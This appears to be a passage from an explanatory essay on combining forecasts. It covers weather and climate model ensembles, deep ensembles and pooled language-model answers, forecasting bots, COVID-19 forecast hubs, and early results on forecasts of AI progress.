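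The best AI ensembles are clearly better than physics-based ones, though not all are, and the computing needed for large ensembles is falling. Astra, a model from Seoul National University, can produce 50 forecast runs, each covering 15 days, in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) reports that Astra beats ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 98% of 570 combinations of weather measurement and forecast range.

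### One strong model or a pool?

Hurricane forecasts provide some of the best evidence for relying on a single strong model. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many models before issuing an official track forecast. In 2025 the official forecasts beat most individual models and most consensus forecasts, which average several models. However, the average of DeepMind's runs did slightly better at short range (National Hurricane Center, 2026). Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by September 2026 DeepMind's track forecasts had been more accurate that year than the official forecasts and all other public guidance, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

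Many runs of one strong model can therefore beat a pool of older ones. But a British test suggests that adding even a weaker model to a strong one can help. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues combined AIFS with the UK Met Office's detailed physics-based ensemble, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was more accurate at each forecast range. The Met Office's model was better for the first four days and AIFS on the fifth, but the combination beat both on all five. Adding ECMWF's physics-based ensemble as a third model improved the forecasts further.

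The test makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. The researchers based the weights on accuracy in the same months they used to score the forecasts, and they did not correct for ensemble size, although the Met Office's ensemble had 18 runs and AIFS had 50. The Met Office's model was also not far enough ahead of AIFS to count as dominant.

The test also showed that combining models helps less when they share a history. In forecasts two days ahead, diversity (the term subtracted in the ambiguity decomposition) reduced the error by about 12% when the researchers combined AIFS with the Met Office's model, but by only about 9% with ECMWF's physics-based model. AIFS learned from a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF had made with that physics-based model, which probably explains some of the overlap between the two. WeatherNext 3 learned partly from the same reconstruction,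 and Rasp and colleagues note that AI models inherit biases from such data.

Forecasters can also correct overconfidence without adding another model. A standard method adjusts the ensemble's average and spread at each station:

corrected average = a₀ + a₁ × (average of the runs)

corrected variance = b₀ + b₁ × (variance of the runs)

Past forecasts determine the four constants. If the runs have been too close together, the second equation widens the spread. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues found that this correction improved both AI and physics-based ensembles, and that combining still helped afterwards. A single model with a good record can therefore recover some of what Hagedorn and colleagues gained by pooling, but the correction requires known outcomes from past forecasts.

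### Climate models and their ancestry

Longer-range forecasts can be checked against fewer outcomes. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes the experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead that ECMWF introduced in December 2026. Forecasters can score those over eight separate six-week periods a year. They can score a projection of the temperature in 2100 only once, and only if emissions follow the path it assumed. Scientists can compare climate models with the past, but the developers already know what happened and may have adjusted their models to fit it.

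Climate scientists therefore can't measure how correlated the models' errors about the future are, but they have good reason to expect the models to share many errors. Research centres borrow code from each other. The British model UKESM1 builds on HadGEM3, also British, and Australia's ACCESS-CM2 uses a version of HadGEM3's atmosphere component. The US Department of Energy's E3SM began as a copy of CESM, a model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Even teams that write their own code read the same papers and often simplify clouds in similar ways. They have to simplify because no global model has a fine enough grid to represent each cloud.

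Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared 24 models' errors in simulating the twentieth-century climate. They estimated that the models contained about as much information as eight independent ones. Removing models from the same centre did not eliminate this overlap, because the similarities extended across the whole group.

Models with shared ancestry can still produce very different results. Norway's NorESM2 uses much of CESM2's code, but it warms by about 2.5°C when carbon dioxide doubles, while CESM2 warms by about 5°C. A family tree can suggest which models might share errors, but scientists have to compare the models' output to check.

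### The hot-model problem

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In the models prepared for the sixth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. The assessment, published in 2021, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. About a fifth of the models were above that range, mostly because their clouds amplified warming more strongly. They included HadGEM3 and UKESM1, which share much of their code, so weighting every model equally would have counted that code twice.

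Several of these hot models also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers recorded. CESM2's simulation of the last ice age was far colder than geological evidence indicates.

Earlier IPCC reports had mostly given each model equal weight, a practice known as model democracy. Even so, the fifth assessment gave the range that contained 90% of the models only about a two-thirds chance of containing the truth. The sixth based its main temperature projections on models together with observed warming and a separate estimate of climate sensitivity, which drew on the physics of clouds and other processes, the temperature record and ancient climates.

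The IPCC departed from equal weighting here but still combined sources, reducing the influence of a group of similar models by bringing in other kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Brunner and colleagues (2020) tried a more mechanical approach, giving less weight to models that fitted past observations poorly or closely resembled other models. Under very high emissions, this lowered the average projected warming from 1995–2014 to the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C.

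Dropping the hot models would waste information, since a model that warms too fast may still simulate rainfall well. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and colleagues suggest studying each model's results at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of the year it reaches that level. A hot model can then contribute to estimates of regional effects without distorting the estimate of how soon they will occur.

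### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among models supports a conclusion only if the models would have been less likely to agree on it if it were false. If ten models all predict that a region will become drier but calculate rainfall with the same code, they provide no more evidence than one of them would, like the two advisers who read the same file.

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined what agreement among climate models can establish. Agreement might show that a prediction is probably true, justify much more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure, so that a claim to have evidence would survive the failure of one model's assumptions. Parker concluded that the arguments she considered supported none of these inferences when the climate models of the time agreed on an interesting prediction about the future.

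For example, if all the models agree on a prediction and at least one of them is probably right about it, the prediction is probably true. But scientists build the best models they can, and don't choose them to cover every plausible way the climate might work. So the truth can lie outside the models' whole range of predictions, as it did in some of Hagedorn and colleagues' seasonal forecasts. A long record of correct predictions by the group would also be a reason to trust their agreement, but there isn't one for climate change late in this century. Parker's conclusion doesn't make the predictions doubtful, because basic physics and observations may support them independently of the agreement.

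The philosopher Corey Dethier accepts most of this but thinks the problem lies with agreement rather than with the models. If every model projects between 3°C and 4°C of warming, they all agree that it will exceed 2°C, and also that it will be between 2.5°C and 5°C. Both statements could be true, so counting the models that support each one doesn't help to choose between them. It also discards the models' actual projections. Agreement is more informative when the possibilities exclude each other, as when a region could become either wetter or drier. Even then, its value depends on whether the models could have gone wrong in different ways.

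## Ensembles of neural networks and language models

Climate scientists have few outcomes against which to check how much their models' errors overlap, but neural network researchers can train the same network many times and score every copy on thousands of questions with known answers. They can also use the same computing power for one larger network, to compare a group directly with a single strong model.

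A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into probabilities for the possible answers. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. To make a deep ensemble, researchers:

1. give several identical networks different random starting weights
2. train each one separately on all the examples, in a different random order
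3. average the probabilities that the trained networks give for a new input.

If one network gives "dog" 95% and "fox" 5%, and another gives "dog" 15% and "fox" 85%, their average is 55% for "dog" and 45% for "fox". The ensemble is much less confident than either network, which is sensible when two runs of the same training produce opposite answers.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended this as an easy way to get better probabilities from networks, which tend to be overconfident. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The Brier scores here are on the 0-to-2 scale:

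| Networks averaged | Share of photographs misclassified | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.275 |

Adding a second network produced about half of the improvement that ten networks achieved. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters, for which no answer could be right. Averaging more networks made the answers less confident. A rival method, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, often still gave confident answers.

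They also tried training each network on its own random sample of the examples, as people often do with decision trees. This made the ensemble worse. Networks need a lot of data, and such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so training on less data hurt the ensemble more than the extra differences between networks helped it.

### Why random starts give different networks

Many different settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, and a network's random starting weights influence which one it ends up with. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found that networks trained from separate starts had almost unrelated weights and often made different predictions, while snapshots of one network at different stages of training mostly made the same predictions.

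The gap was also large on unfamiliar inputs. When networks trained on pictures of objects had to classify pictures of digits, the disagreement score was 0.384 between networks trained from separate starts, 0.153 between snapshots of one training run, and 0.034 between copies that Fort and colleagues made by slightly changing one network's weights.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much diversity is lost when members share the first part of their training and then separate. In small language models, the loss roughly followed

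share of diversity lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445.

Networks that share the first 10% of their training lose about 31% of their diversity, those that share half lose 63%, and those that share 90% lose 82%. Early training therefore affects diversity out of proportion to its length. A person who guesses twice is in a similar position to networks that separate late, because both guesses draw on the same lifetime of learning.

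### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one of its members. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single larger network offers the same benefits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, an average of four networks and one larger network both had a Brier score of about 0.084. On a newer set of similar pictures, both scored about 0.210.

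The ensemble and the larger network tended to improve on the same pictures. For each picture, Abe and colleagues measured how much each of the two gained over one of the small networks. The two sets of gains had a correlation of 0.81 on the original pictures and 0.76 on the newer ones.

Abe and colleagues found that ensembles had no further advantage on unfamiliar data, where supporters had expected one because disagreement between members might act as a warning. A single network's accuracy on familiar pictures predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and ensembles followed almost exactly the same trend, even when they combined four different designs of network.

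The comparison shows that a single network can match an ensemble, but not that it needs less compute, because Abe and colleagues picked a larger network that performed equally well. They accept that such a network can be hard to train and that ensembling reliably improves performance. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) supports their main point with a proof that, for certain simplified networks, averaging infinitely many gives exactly the same predictions as making one infinitely wide.

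### Forcing networks to disagree

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether increasing diversity by training networks to disagree improves an ensemble. They tested 574 ensembles, most with four members, and used four methods of rewarding or penalizing disagreement during training. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a standard ensemble was right 71.5% of the time, and the strongest reward for disagreement reduced this to 70.2%.

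Large networks are already right and confident about most pictures, and on those pictures disagreement can only do harm. If three networks each give the right answer a probability of 98% and training pushes one down to 50%, the average falls to 82%. Training can't reward disagreement only on the mistakes, because a method that could identify the mistakes could correct them instead. Small networks are unsure or wrong more often, so disagreement can help them more.

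Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) give a related rule in *When are ensembles really effective?* that ensembling helps a lot when members disagree often relative to their error rate. If two networks each misclassify 20% of pictures but disagree on only 4%, both are wrong on at least 18%, and averaging can correct few of those errors. They also found that ensembling helps decision trees considerably more than networks that fit their training data perfectly.

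Combining equally accurate networks of different designs can add diversity without sacrificing accuracy in the individual members. In more than 1,000 such ensembles, Abe and colleagues found a slight benefit from mixing designs. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks available, even though those networks gave nearly identical predictions. Accuracy is therefore the first thing to look for when choosing members for an ensemble of large networks.

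### When training data run out

Work on language models has reopened the question of whether a single larger network can replace an ensemble. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better.

Developers can buy computing power faster than they can find new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) simulated a shortage by training models on only 200 million tokens of text, with repetition allowed. With careful tuning, a single model improved as it grew, but its loss approached an estimated limit of 3.43. The limit for an ensemble of small models was 3.34, which means about 9% more probability on the right token. An ensemble of three small models was enough to beat the estimated limit for a single model of any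 size.

Kim and colleagues lowered the ensemble's limit further, to 3.27, by letting each member fit the training text more closely than is best for a model used alone. Giving up some individual accuracy therefore improved the ensemble here, unlike in Abe and colleagues' experiments with large image networks.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar advantage when training on 100 million tokens. Averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide using the same computing power. Models trained too many times on the same text start to learn its chance patterns, and averaging reduces the part of this error that differs between models.

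Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that when data are less scarce, most ensembles of two or three language models have a higher loss than single models of the same total size or training compute. But the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. In one family, making the models ten times larger reduced their disagreement by about 31% and the error that averaging could not remove by about 42%, so averaging removed a growing share of the remaining error. If both trends continue, ensembles will eventually outperform single models, though nobody has yet trained ensembles large enough to confirm this. Rewarding disagreement didn't speed this up, because it also increased the members' individual errors, which cancelled most of the gain.

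A developer may be able to get most of an ensemble's benefit from a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member. Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beat the 3.43 limit for ordinary single models.

### Asking one language model many times

Users of a language model can pool its answers without training anything. The model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In a method called self-consistency, the user collects many answers and uses the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which sampling 40 answers per problem raised the PaLM model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

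The vote can succeed even if the model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers vary. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over 64 answers is then right about 97% of the time. If one wrong answer instead comes up 40% of the time, the vote is right only about 17% of the time, which is worse than asking once. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the accuracy of small language models on most problems in a set of hard science questions.

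Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which makes them more likely to repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in otherwise identical models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. So when a reasoning model gives the same answer ten times, that answer may still be wrong. Taking a vote among a model's answers and weighting it by the model's confidence didn't solve the problem. None of 280 combinations of method, data set and model reliably beat a plain vote.

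*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested telling a model to approach competition mathematics problems in different ways, with instructions such as "small cases first" and "work backwards". The varied instructions didn't deliver the expected gain, and using a stronger model mattered more. By contrast, the people in Herzog and Hertwig's experiment did benefit from looking for reasons why their first answer was wrong.

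### Mixing different language models

Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes than one model does. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged several models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. A mixture of openly available models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni.

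That comparison can't show how much of the gain came from using different models and how much came from making many attempts. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) separated the two by combining repeated answers from the best model alone. This beat the mixture on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the models in the mixture varied in quality, though mixing still helped in some situations. These results fit the two-adviser rule, since a weaker adviser has to make quite different mistakes to be worth including.

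Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement even when both models were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9%, although nobody had announced a connection between them. These are extreme pairs, but more accurate models generally had more similar errors, so combining better models may help less.

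*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison favors the best model, because it was chosen by its score on these same questions. A vote among only the top few models might also have done better than a vote among all 15.

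### Language models in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), an early study, used questions from a real tournament to compare the median forecast of a varied group of language models with that of the human participants. The models' median was about as accurate as the humans'.

Professional forecasters set a higher standard. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs live tournaments in which automated forecasters, or bots, use language models and usually search for news. It then compares a team of top bots with a team of professionals chosen for their records. For each question, the score is

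100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
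| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%, too small to distinguish from luck on 99 questions. Almost all of the change came between the last two comparisons, after four tournaments with no clear improvement. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but the bots made up most of the difference with larger wins on the rest.

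Individual professionals were still ahead of individual bots. When Metaculus ranked them together, professionals took nine of the top ten places. The professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so each forecast may already have included some of the group's knowledge.

Pooling forecasts helped the bots up to a point. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Metaculus had ranked the bots on separate questions, so luck on the questions used in this comparison didn't affect which bots were chosen. Teams larger than ten did worse as weaker bots joined, much as a select crowd can beat a whole crowd. The scores were too noisy to show which of the smaller team sizes was best.

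These figures understate the total benefit of pooling, because many bots are already ensembles. Each of Metaculus's own bots makes five forecasts and combines them. Many bots also use the same models. In a survey of the other bots' makers, the ten best-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. The maker of the highest-placed open-source bot, which finished 11th of 173, included Grok because its errors overlapped less with those of the other models. Metaculus suggests testing teams of bots that complement each other, since a bot with a mediocre overall record may still be good at questions that the leaders get wrong.

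## Combined forecasts of COVID-19 and what happened at turning points

The COVID-19 pandemic was a large real-time test of combined forecasts because dozens of teams predicted the same numbers every week for about two years. Successive waves rose and fell within months, so the pandemic also tested these forecasts at turning points, when a process changes direction or speed.

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Any team could submit forecasts in the hub's format. By May 2022 the hub had collected more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). Some models simulated how infections spread, while others mostly extrapolated recent trends. Every submission had a time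 stamp, so nobody could revise a forecast unnoticed after seeing the outcome.

For each state and week, a team forecasting deaths submitted 23 numbers. The middle one was the median, which the team thought deaths were equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Each of the others was a level that deaths had a given chance of staying below, from 1%, 2.5% and 5% up to 99%. The numbers at 2.5% and 97.5% form a 95% interval, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

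The hub then combined the teams' numbers separately at each level. If three models put the 97.5% level at 120, 150 and 900 deaths, their mean is 390 and their median is 150. The hub started with means but switched to medians in July 2020, because software errors and glitches in the data sometimes made a model's forecast absurd.

### The weighted interval score

The weighted interval score measures how good such a set of numbers is, and lower scores are better. Each interval's score is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the outcome's distance from the interval, multiplied by 4 for a 50% interval and by 40 for a 95% interval.

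In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The interval is 20 wide and the outcome falls 10 below it, so the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. An interval from 10 to 90 would have avoided the penalty for missing but scored 80 for its width.

The full score adds half the median's error, a quarter of the 50% interval's score and a fortieth of the 95% interval's score, then divides by the number of intervals plus one half. If the team's median was 50 and its 95% interval ran from 20 to 80, the result is

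(0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.025 × 60) / 2.5 = 10.6 deaths.

A team that had submitted only the number 50 would have scored 20, the difference between its forecast and the actual number. With more intervals, the score approximates the continuous ranked probability score that developers use to train AI weather ensembles.

Scores are higher when more people are dying, so evaluators divide them by a baseline's score. The hub's baseline predicted that last week's number would repeat, with a range based on past weekly changes. A relative score of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline, after an adjustment for teams that skipped some weeks or states.

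### Rarely the best, usually near the top

Cramer, Ray and colleagues compared 28 models of deaths, including the ensemble and the baseline, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021:

| Model | Relative score | Outcomes inside the 50% interval | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
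| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |

Half of the other 26 models scored worse than about 0.89, so the ensemble was much better than a typical member but only slightly better than the two leaders. UMass-MechBayes and the ensemble were the only models to finish in the top three in three of the pandemic's four phases. Someone who had picked UMass-MechBayes early and stayed with it would have lost little accuracy, although only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location.

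The ensemble ranked in the top half of models for more than 75% of its forecasts, yet it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. An invented example shows how both can be true. Four models predict deaths in four weeks, and the ensemble is their median. The true number is always 100, and the table shows how far off each forecast is:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average error |
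|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | −40 | +35 | −12 | 22 |
| Model B | −30 | +1 | +12 | +40 | 20.75 |
| Model C | +9 | +30 | −2 | −35 | 19 |
| Model D | +40 | −7 | −25 | +2 | 18.5 |
| Ensemble | +4 | −3 | +5 | −5 | 4.25 |

The ensemble comes second every week because a different model happens to land almost exactly on the truth each time, but it is the only forecast with no bad weeks. The real hub's advantage was much smaller because its members' errors overlapped. A low average error suits a health department that uses a new forecast every week, but it may matter less to someone making a single decision.

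Ensembles had also done well in earlier forecasts of influenza, Ebola and dengue, but they don't always beat even a simple baseline. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* mentions a project on West Nile virus in which the historical average was more accurate than both the ensemble and most of the individual models.

### Too low on the way up, too high on the way down

The hub's ensemble tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained the outcome at least 95% of the time, but they were very wide. The ensemble's worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts was in early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 models beat it.

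Forecasts of cases were less reliable than forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's forecasts for the following week.

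The models were often late as well as overconfident. They predicted a clear increase most often for weeks when a wave was already peaking. The baseline, which always predicted no change, did better than most teams while cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider. In the last set of ensemble forecasts that the CDC published, the outcome fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at each horizon from one to four weeks ahead. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

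Deaths were easier to predict than cases because people who died had usually appeared in the case counts first. Nearly all the models of deaths used case data, but modellers had no similarly dependable early signal for cases. This is unfortunate because a warning about cases gives governments more time to act.

In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in a similar hub covering 32 countries. Its ensemble beat 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths, but performed poorly at longer ranges when trends changed. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the rebound caused by the Alpha variant in March 2021 was also hard to predict in those countries. An earlier pre-registered study of the two countries,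 covering ten weeks in late 2020, found that ensembles did well but did not clearly dominate single models.

In England, government and university modellers combined their projections of hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths with equal weights. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) examines the results for the Omicron waves of 2021 and 2022. For admissions, the combination was steadier than any single model, and only one model had a better median score. The combination did worst around peaks and troughs. All the models tended to predict too many admissions, particularly near peaks, and none captured the return of waves roughly every ten weeks. The modellers had designed them to look only four to six weeks ahead and assumed that policy would not change.

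### Errors that the models shared

Before a turning point, most of the models missed in the same direction, so averaging couldn't cancel their errors. The models often assumed that recent conditions would continue. Only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Suppose a state had 1,000 cases last week and will have 2,000 two weeks from now. Five models predict 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,900. Their median is 1,200 and their mean is 1,300. Adding more models like the first four won't bring either much closer to 2,000.

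Karlen-pypm is a real counterpart to the model that forecasts 1,900. In July 2021, it was the only model in the US hub that predicted rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, as Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) report in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. A median gives a single outlying forecast very little influence. This protected the hub from software errors, but it also meant that the one model that was right barely affected the ensemble. Removing extreme forecasts beforehand would have the same drawback. Cluster thinking similarly limits the influence of outlying perspectives, so it can fail in the same way.

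But trusting Karlen-pypm alone would also have been risky. It kept predicting growth as the Delta wave began to wane, and its score went from best to worst in a few weeks.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues warn that judging models only by how they did at turning points could reward those that regularly predict dramatic changes, including when none occur. The bold forecasts of Tetlock's hedgehogs posed the same problem.

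A combined forecast that can't predict a turning point might still show enough uncertainty about it, depending on how the modellers combine the intervals. Suppose one model's 95% interval runs from 90 to 110 and another's from 190 to 210. Averaging the ends gives an interval from 140 to 160, a range to which both models assign very low probability. Pooling the probabilities instead gives a 50% chance of a number near 100 and a 50% chance of a number near 200, so disagreement between the models widens the forecast.

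The US hub combined its members' forecasts at each quantile level, so its intervals were about as wide as a typical member's. When most members' intervals were too narrow, the ensemble's were too. The English group pooled its models' probabilities, and its combined intervals were better calibrated than any single model's at most forecast horizons, though they were too wide for deaths.

### Weighting models by past performance

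Equal weights are hard to beat in economic forecasting, and the hubs could test whether the same was true of epidemics. Ray and colleagues took a weighted median of forecasts from the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks, giving the better models more weight. They chose this method before testing it on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022, where it beat the equal-weight median for deaths but did worse for cases.

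For deaths, a few models such as UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm were good most of the time, so past scores were a useful guide. The weighted ensemble beat the equal-weight one nearly every week, and the hub adopted it for deaths in November 2021.

For cases, the weights changed too late. Karlen-pypm did well at the start of the Delta wave, so it received more weight just before its forecasts became much too high. The same happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, one of the few models to capture the start of the Omicron wave. Ray and colleagues later calculated the best weights in hindsight, which gave each model more weight early in its wave and less as the peak approached. Weights based on 12 weeks of past scores can't change that quickly.

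Ray and colleagues also tried limiting how much weight one model could have. For forecasts of cases, a maximum of about 20% or 30% worked best, and most of the improvement came near the peaks of waves. The hub introduced a 30% limit in January 2022. These results are some evidence for keeping any one model from dominating, although the researchers chose the limit after seeing them. Limiting a model's weight is also milder than capping extreme conclusions, because a model with 30% of the weight can still predict any number.

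*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) presents a stronger case for weights. The researchers took forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead in 49 states during 2021 and tested whether each forecaster's miscalibration in a state was too large to be luck. A perfect forecaster would fail this test in two or three of the 49 states by chance.

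An ensemble with equal weights failed in almost 75% of the states and the hub's ensemble failed in 12 states, while one weighted by past calibration and precision failed in none. But Colonna and colleagues calculated those weights from the same 2021 outcomes they used for the test, so forecasters could not have used them at the time. The ensembles also differed in how they combined forecasts, since the equal-weight ensemble averaged probabilities while the hub's, which also weighted its members equally for most of the year, took medians. On a score that rewards both calibration and narrow intervals, the hub's ensemble did better than the weighted one in the median state, at 0.32 to 0.21.

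Sherratt and colleagues compared weights and averaging methods directly on the European forecasts. These are errors relative to the baseline:

| Forecast | Median, equal weights | Median, weighted | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.81 | 0.65 |
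| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Using a median mattered more than choosing weights. The equal-weight mean had 81% more error than the baseline when forecasting deaths one week ahead. Weighting removed most of that excess error, but the median avoided it without using any record of past performance.

In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used the European data for five countries to build thousands of smaller ensembles from the available models. Accuracy improved most as ensembles grew from two to four members, then levelled off or improved more slowly, as expected when members' errors are correlated.

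Using only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks gave no consistent improvement over using them all. Select crowds had worked with economists' forecasts, but the ranking of epidemic models may change too quickly for the method to help. Mixing different types of model had no clear benefit either, but that comparison is weak because few of the ensembles contained only one type.

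Becker and colleagues cite similar results from other projects. A 2024 study of US influenza and COVID-19 forecasts found diminishing returns from combining more than four models. A 2025 study of nowcasts, which estimate current numbers before all the reports have arrived, found no consistent gain from selecting or weighting models. Becker and colleagues advise organizers to collect around four to six models and take their unweighted median. They add that their data included no clearly poor models or near-duplicates, so selection might still help with a set that does.

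## How combined forecasts of AI progress have done

AI has improved faster than many forecasters expected, and researchers have recorded what large groups predicted beforehand. As with the waves of COVID-19, these records show how well a combined forecast does when most of the individual forecasts underestimate how fast things will change.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore heard each other's arguments, which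 can improve forecasts but can also make people's errors more alike.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the group to the 84th percentile. But individual participants beat neither of two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The median forecast may have done slightly better than "no change", but it did not beat the trend rule.

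The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Their overall success therefore doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the speed of AI progress.

On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
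|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
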